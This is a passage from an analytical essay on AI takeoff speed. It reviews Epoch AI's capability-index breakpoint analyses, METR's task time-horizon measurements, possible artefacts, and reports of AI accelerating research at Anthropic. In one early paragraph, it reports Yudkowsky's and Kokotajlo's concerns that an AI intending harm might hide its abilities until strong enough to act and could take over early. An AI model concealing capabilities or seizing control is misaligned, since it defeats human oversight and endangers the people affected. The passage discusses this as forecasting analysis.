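The gradualists' best reply is that a rate change, unlike a jump, gives developers intermediate systems to learn from. Christiano expects AI that is mediocre at improving itself before AI that is great at it. Developers could study how the weaker systems fail and use them to help supervise slightly stronger ones. After a large jump, the weaker systems might be too far behind the new ones to help supervise them. But how much developers learn will depend on how long each stage lasts, which may be only months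 in a fast takeoff.

Yudkowsky also doubts that the intermediate stages would be easy to see. According to Alexander, Yudkowsky argues that regulation could keep useful systems such as self-driving cars out of the economy until it is too late for them to serve as a warning. An AI that intended harm might also hide its abilities until it was strong enough to act. Kokotajlo, who worked on the AI Impacts investigation, argues that AI could take over before economic growth speeds up at all. If so, measures of what AI systems can do are a better place to look for early signs of takeoff than world output.

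## Has AI progress itself shown jumps or rate changes?

AI Impacts examined two trends in AI and found no jump in either. One was the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018, which rose so steadily that a rating about four years ahead of the trend stood out in 2008. The other was the error rate in a yearly image-recognition competition. AlexNet, a neural network, won the 2012 competition by such a wide margin that much of the field switched to its approach.

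The AlexNet result is weak evidence because the competition began only in 2010. The winning error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011, and AlexNet then cut it to about 16%. That put AlexNet about three years ahead of a straight line through the first two points. On that trend, a ten-year jump would have required the error rate to fall by more than 26 percentage points from 25.8%, so even a perfect system would not have counted. AI Impacts also tried the logarithm and the inverse of the error rate, which have no such limit, but two points are too few to establish any trend.

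### A faster rate since 2024

Much better data now come from the research group Epoch AI, which combines AI models' scores on many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score for general ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The scale is arbitrary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

In its first analysis, Epoch AI took 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025 and kept the 17 that had set a record. It fitted one straight line to these records, then two lines that met at a breakpoint, trying 5,000 possible dates for the break. In the best fit, progress sped up from about 8 points a year to about 15 on 8 April 2024. Epoch AI then resampled the data 2,000 times, and the two lines fit better than the single line in 80 to 90% of the samples, even after a penalty for their extra complexity. The date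 of the break is much less certain, with a 90% interval from March 2023 to August 2024. Because the two lines had to meet, this design could not have detected a jump. Epoch AI also did not compare the two-line fit with a smooth exponential curve.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) dealt with both problems by comparing eight curves, including a single line, several smoothly accelerating curves, and a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem step by step before answering, and OpenAI released the first ones in September 2024. The researchers fitted each curve to the early data, measured how well it predicted the next six months, then added another data point and repeated the test. A curve that only fits the noise in old data does badly on this test.

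Progress had clearly sped up on three of the four measures, which were the ECI, the time horizon (the length of task that AI can complete) and an index of mathematical ability. Two separate lines predicted these measures best, showing a one-off jump for reasoning models followed by progress two to three times as fast. A single line best fitted the fourth measure, from a machine-learning benchmark called WeirdML V2. This benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in training. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change would be hard to detect.

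The evidence for a speed-up is therefore much stronger than the evidence for a sudden one. On each of the three measures, some of the smooth curves predicted about as well as the two lines. Epoch AI's scores also suggest that the speed-up began before reasoning models. The highest score among non-reasoning models rose by less than three points in the 14 months after GPT-4's release in March 2023, then by almost nine points in the next nine and a half months, to February 2025. Individual scores are uncertain by several points, so this is only weak evidence, but the pattern fits a break in April 2024 better than one in September.

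### How large was the step?

As of November 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts progress at 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. The underlying data are from 1 September. Extending the old line to June 2026, when a model last set a record in these data, shows how much of the lead came from the step and how much from the faster rate:

| | September 2024 | June 2026 |
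| --- | --- | --- |
| Old trend | 132.6 | 143.7 |
| Reasoning trend | 137.3 | 162.0 |
| Lead in points | 4.7 | 18.2 |
| Lead in years at the old rate | 0.7 | 2.9 |

The step was worth about nine months of progress. A ten-year jump would have needed about 64 points, but the whole rise from GPT-4 to the June 2026 record was 36. Neither the step nor the faster rate that followed would meet AI Impacts' threshold, which requires a larger jump when the existing trend is faster. Yet within two years the best models were almost three years ahead of the old trend, and about three-quarters of that lead came from the faster rate.

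The step was also hard to recognise at the time. One of the first reasoning models, o1-mini, scored 136.6, within the 90% range for the old trend. Its successor, o1, scored well above that range three months later. But Epoch AI's first analysis used data up to December 2025, some 20 months after the break it identified.

### How long a task can AI complete?

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures ability in units that are easier to interpret. It times skilled professionals on tasks, mostly in software. For each AI system, it then fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks take people longer. The system's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a system can manage, and the system itself usually works several times faster than a person.

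Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They put growth from 2023 to 2025 within 11% of the long-run rate, so a year after Epoch AI's breakpoint there was still little sign of a change. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and estimated the doubling times again. The last column shows how far a five-hour horizon would grow in a year at each of the new rates:

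| Trend fitted from | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Five hours after a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 18 hours |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 34 hours |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 86 hours |

Some of the apparent speed-up comes from the choice of tasks. The new set of tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which makes the trend since 2023 steeper. But with either set, the doubling time is shorter when the trend is measured from a later date.

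Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, had to choose between these rates. In mid-January 2026, the best measured horizon was about five hours. She explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median to 24 because progress might have sped up, and gave 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. About five weeks later, METR added an estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Cotra gives as about 12 hours. That was already half her median for the end of the year, and she now guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December.

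That revision may have gone too far. METR published new estimates, using much longer tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. A working week is about 40 hours, which is the top of Cotra's original range and well short of 100 hours. The comparison is loose, because the tasks have changed and the estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Still, a forecaster who used the trend since 2023 would have come closer than either of Cotra's guesses.

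### Could the speed-up be an artefact?

One objection is that an index like the ECI has no natural scale, so a rise from 150 to 160 points may not represent the same gain in ability as a rise from 130 to 140. If equal gains in ability add more points higher up the scale, steady progress will look like acceleration.

Time horizons have a natural unit but a similar problem. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

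This correction would make the speed-up look larger. In METR's original estimates, the horizon rose from five minutes for GPT-4 to 22 minutes for o1-preview in September 2024, doubling about every nine months. All of that growth was in the range where Fithian found that doublings were easy. The horizon then rose from 39 minutes for o1 to 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, doubling about every four months in a range where each doubling is harder.

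The longest horizons are also the least reliable. METR warned in 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). In its *Progress Report* (2026), it described those tasks as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could already do almost all of them. When METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, horizons for recent models fell by up to 20%, and those for earlier models fell by less. But a 20% cut is only about a third of a doubling, or roughly five weeks of progress at the recent rate.

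The growth rate seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. Plausible errors moved individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. ErnestScribbler could not test with the available data whether METR had given harder tasks to more skilled people, which is a possible source of bias.

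A more serious worry is that the measures agree because they test similar skills. The three that sped up in Epoch AI's study mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Such tasks suit reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, and developers have deliberately targeted them. Agreement among these three measures is therefore much weaker evidence of faster general progress than agreement among independent ones would be.

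The exception, WeirdML, is also a coding benchmark, so the speed-up may not extend to all of programming. *WeirdML Time Horizons* finds a steady trend from June 2023 to February 2026, with the horizon doubling about every five months. In its data, o1-preview had more than three times the horizon of the best model listed three months earlier, but growth afterwards was no faster than before. That looks more like a jump than a change in rate, though the estimates are imprecise (the range for GPT-4 is four to 51 minutes).

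METR's November tests included tasks that require judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show that AI is still weaker at such work, but we would need comparable scores from earlier models to tell whether it is improving faster than it used to.

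### Is the speed-up temporary?

Even a real speed-up might not last. Reinforcement learning started with a small share of the computing power used for training, so developers could expand it very quickly. Once it takes up a large share, they can expand it only about as fast as their total computing power grows. Progress might then return to its old rate. AI would stay permanently ahead of the old trend, but the gap would stop growing.

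Evidence from Anthropic supports the first part of this argument. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. A lower loss means better prediction. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, compares models using Anthropic's own version of the ECI. GPT-4o and o1 had about the same loss, but o1 scored 15.5 points higher, which is more than two years of progress at the old rate. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Much of the gain therefore came after pretraining.

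Progress shows little sign yet of returning to the old rate. METR's latest doubling time is still under four months, more than two years after the first reasoning models. The ECI trend is less clear. Its record rose at about 13 points a year from September 2024 to October 2025, and at about 18 from then until June 2026. But no model had beaten the June record by mid-August, and counting those two months lowers the later rate to about 14. In mid-August the record was two points below the trend line, which is within the normal scatter.

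Inside Anthropic, progress may have sped up a second time. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR used unusual access to the company to examine how much AI was speeding up its research. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) summarises the main public finding, which is that progress on Anthropic's index was about twice as fast from October 2025 to October 2026 as in the year before. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), METR guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

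Outsiders cannot check most of this, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

If METR is right about Anthropic, the source of fast progress may have changed. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks some of the recent speed-up came from reinforcement learning making progress easier, without any increase in research effort. AI that does research, by contrast, adds to that effort. Cotra estimates that doubling the overall pace would require AI to make researchers perhaps ten times as productive, since progress also depends on computing power for experiments and training. She expects this multiple would have to keep growing to hold the new pace, because researchers would use up the easy ideas sooner. The gain from reinforcement learning could therefore already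 be fading without a slowdown in the overall trend, if AI research assistance is making up the difference.
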